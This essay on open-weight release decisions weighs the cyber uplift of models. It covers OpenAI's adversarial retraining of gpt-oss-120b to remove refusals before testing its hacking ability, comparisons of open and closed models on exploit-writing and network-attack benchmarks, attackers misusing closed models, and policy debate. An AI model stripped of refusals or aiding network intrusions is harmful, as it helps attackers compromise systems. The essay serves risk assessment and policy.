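Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer should assess the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make from them. It can do this by privately retraining the model as an attacker would.

The developer then has to estimate the retrained model's uplift. Suppose the retrained model completes 30 attack tasks out of 100 and the best existing open-weight model completes 28. The new model is fairly dangerous, but releasing it adds little to what attackers can already do. If the best existing model completes only five, the release adds a lot.

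OpenAI published an early test of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it answered difficult science questions as well as before.

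For the cybersecurity test, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line, standard penetration-testing software and web access. They blocked websites that contained the solutions. They then tested it on harder challenges from professional competitions and on five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps together.

The training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and they stayed below those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

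Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. OpenAI had also already trained it heavily to work as an agent. Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but so many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

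OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the original model.

This was a much better basis for the decision than counting how often the unmodified model refused. But the cybersecurity part didn't really measure uplift, because the only outside comparison was with o3, whose users OpenAI can ban. In biology, the researchers did compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models, though they didn't retrain those models. They should have compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on hacking too.

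The training set also had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model's tools were fairly basic. Attackers can keep improving the training data and the tools for years after a release, so a developer should leave a wide margin between its test result and the level it considers dangerous.

### How far open models trail

Uplift depends on what other open-weight models can do, so the test needs an up-to-date baseline. In July 2026, AISI, the British institute that had tested Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

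AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step company network described earlier, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, then seven months old. Open models were also cheaper: a long run on that network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

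The Decoder reports a similar estimate from Lyptus Research, which puts the best open models 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. Lyptus measures models by how long the tasks they can handle would take a person, and found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

Later that month AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release with open weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) reports the results:

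| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing benchmark score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits giving full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of about five months. But Kimi K3 never took full control of its target on the exploit benchmark, while the best closed models did so about half the time. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model was much better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but solved none of the hardest vulnerability research problems.

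These results make the headline *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) look premature. Uren wrote in June that open models had closed the gap. They were close on many tasks, but in July they were still far behind at writing complete exploits, Mythos Preview's main advantage.

A lag of four to seven months would have brought open models to Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. AISI warned against such extrapolation because its estimate came from models that preceded the big jump in April. AISI also didn't try to maximize the open models' performance or retrain them for attacks, so its figures may understate what a determined attacker could do.

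The lag in ability also differs from the delay attackers experience. CAISI tested the closed models with their outside safeguards switched off, but an ordinary user faces those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. For an attacker without special access, a slightly weaker open model may already be the better tool. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also distinguishes the gap in release dates, which is the only one AISI measured, from the time attackers take to switch models and the time before attacks or defences are in use.

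### Two very different releases

By this test, publishing Foundation-Sec-8B was an easy decision. Anyone who wanted a security adviser could already download Llama 3.1 70B, which knew more overall. Attackers could also get WhiteRabbitNeo, an open model that its makers had tuned for offensive work and left uncensored. Quiz scores alone can't rule out that someone could make Cisco's model dangerous through clever retraining. But a model with 15 times as many parameters couldn't get through a simple simulated network even after OpenAI's expensive retraining, so an 8-billion-parameter model from the same year was very unlikely to do better.

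Releasing the weights of Foundation-Sec-8B modestly benefited security teams that couldn't send their data elsewhere. A benefit of that size is enough to justify releasing a model that gives attackers almost no additional capability.

Antares is a slightly harder case because it searches real code. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) say in *Antares* that the model still struggles with large programs and with flaws spread across several places. On Cisco's own benchmark of 500 tasks, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.209 out of 1 for picking the right files, against 0.221 for GPT-5.5 and 0.186 for GLM-5.2. Each model could run only 15 commands per task, which may have held back the larger ones. Scanning all the code took Antares about 15 minutes and cost under $1, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost more than $100.

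Antares's accuracy gives attackers little that GLM-5.2 didn't already offer. Its low price could matter more because it makes searching thousands of projects affordable, but defenders benefit in the same way, and they have to scan again whenever their code changes. Antares doesn't write exploits, but an attacker could pass its list of files to another model that does, so a developer should test a specialised model both alone and alongside the best free models. Even so, publishing the smaller versions seems reasonable. On this evidence, holding back the largest made little difference to safety, because it scored only 0.223.

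If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have had to remove its refusals but not train it to hack. No open model came close to it at writing exploits. Even three months later, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 tries to write one that gave full control. Releasing the weights would have greatly increased what attackers could do, at a time when thousands of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed.

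The answer for such a model can change once somebody else publishes an equally good one, because releasing a second adds much less risk. But Wallace and colleagues warn that developers who consider only this marginal risk could reach a very dangerous level through a series of small steps that each look harmless. They recommend considering absolute risk too. For example, a developer might refuse to publish any model that can reliably attack well-defended networks, whatever its competitors have released.

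### Saxe's argument for wide release

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who co-wrote Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, thinks such caution makes people less safe. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) starts from the claim that what matters is who adopts AI fastest. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. They also have more to gain from better tools, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation they like.

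He points out that AI has been good at writing deceptive messages for several years without transforming crime. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to depend on closed models, whose providers can monitor and block them, when open models are only months behind. He therefore wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

His argument for open weights is mostly about China. The leading open models are increasingly Chinese, and companies are letting AI models run commands on their servers. He fears that if American laboratories stop publishing competitive models, much of the democratic world's computing could depend on models under the Chinese government's indirect control. He accepts that stronger American open models would help attackers work unseen, but considers this the smaller risk. He doesn't think anyone can stop these abilities from spreading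 anyway.

Some of this is convincing, because many organisations get broken into through old software and missing login protections, and cheap AI could help fix both. But attackers have relied on closed models more than he expected. GTG-1002 ran most of its operation on Claude, and two months after his essay Anthropic described several more groups that had done serious damage with its models. That weakens his case for lightly restricted closed models, although it also shows the value of being able to ban users.

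The argument about China also supports less than he asks for. An American company could offer an alternative to Chinese models by matching them at programming, office work and security work, without publishing a model that writes exploits far better than any of them. Matching them would address most of his worry about dependence while giving attackers little new.

### The argument for waiting

The main argument against publishing the strongest models is that a developer can publish a model later but can't take it back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says a lot therefore depends on testing before release, and that tests may be better at detecting danger than at showing a model is safe. For example, OpenAI's retrained model failed to break into the simulated networks, which showed only that one team couldn't make it succeed in 2025. A successful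 break-in would have been clear evidence of danger.

Saxe's defenders also benefit from their numbers only if they act. Judging by Verizon's figures, a few months' warning would be enough for many organisations to install an existing patch. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November 2026. An open model with Mythos Preview's abilities could find many of them, and attackers could exploit them before volunteers had finished patching them.

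Delaying the release of a model's weights keeps the model from defenders who can't use a hosted service, and it delays attackers only until they find a substitute. A delay is most worthwhile when the developer is well ahead of every open model and somebody is using the time to repair software. If open models have caught up or nobody is repairing software, it mostly inconveniences defenders.

### Policy on open weights

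The NTIA report came out in July 2024, when the debate was still fairly theoretical. It called the extra cybersecurity risk from open weights "unclear", noting that attack tools such as Metasploit were already free and that hackers might not bother to change their methods. It also accepted that users could strip out safeguards and that nobody could reverse a release. The benefits it listed included private analysis of sensitive data, lower costs and independent auditing. The agency recommended monitoring the risk and did not call for immediate restrictions.

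That was sensible given the models of the time, but the 2026 tests have made the cybersecurity risk much clearer. An open model that can sometimes take over a small, undefended network by itself is more than a continuation of older free tools.

American policy has mostly favoured openness since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, and in its AI Action Plan in July it encouraged companies to release open models. In draft guidance on misuse, also from 2025, NIST asks developers to test for specific dangers and consider the marginal risk, but compliance is voluntary.

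The European Union's AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights. These duties, which began to apply in August 2025, make a worst-case retraining test an obvious step, although the law doesn't prescribe OpenAI's method.

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would have been nearly useless against an open model. Governments therefore have to act before the weights come out, but they have little power over a developer in another country. The British and American institutes published a warning about Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights were due to be released.
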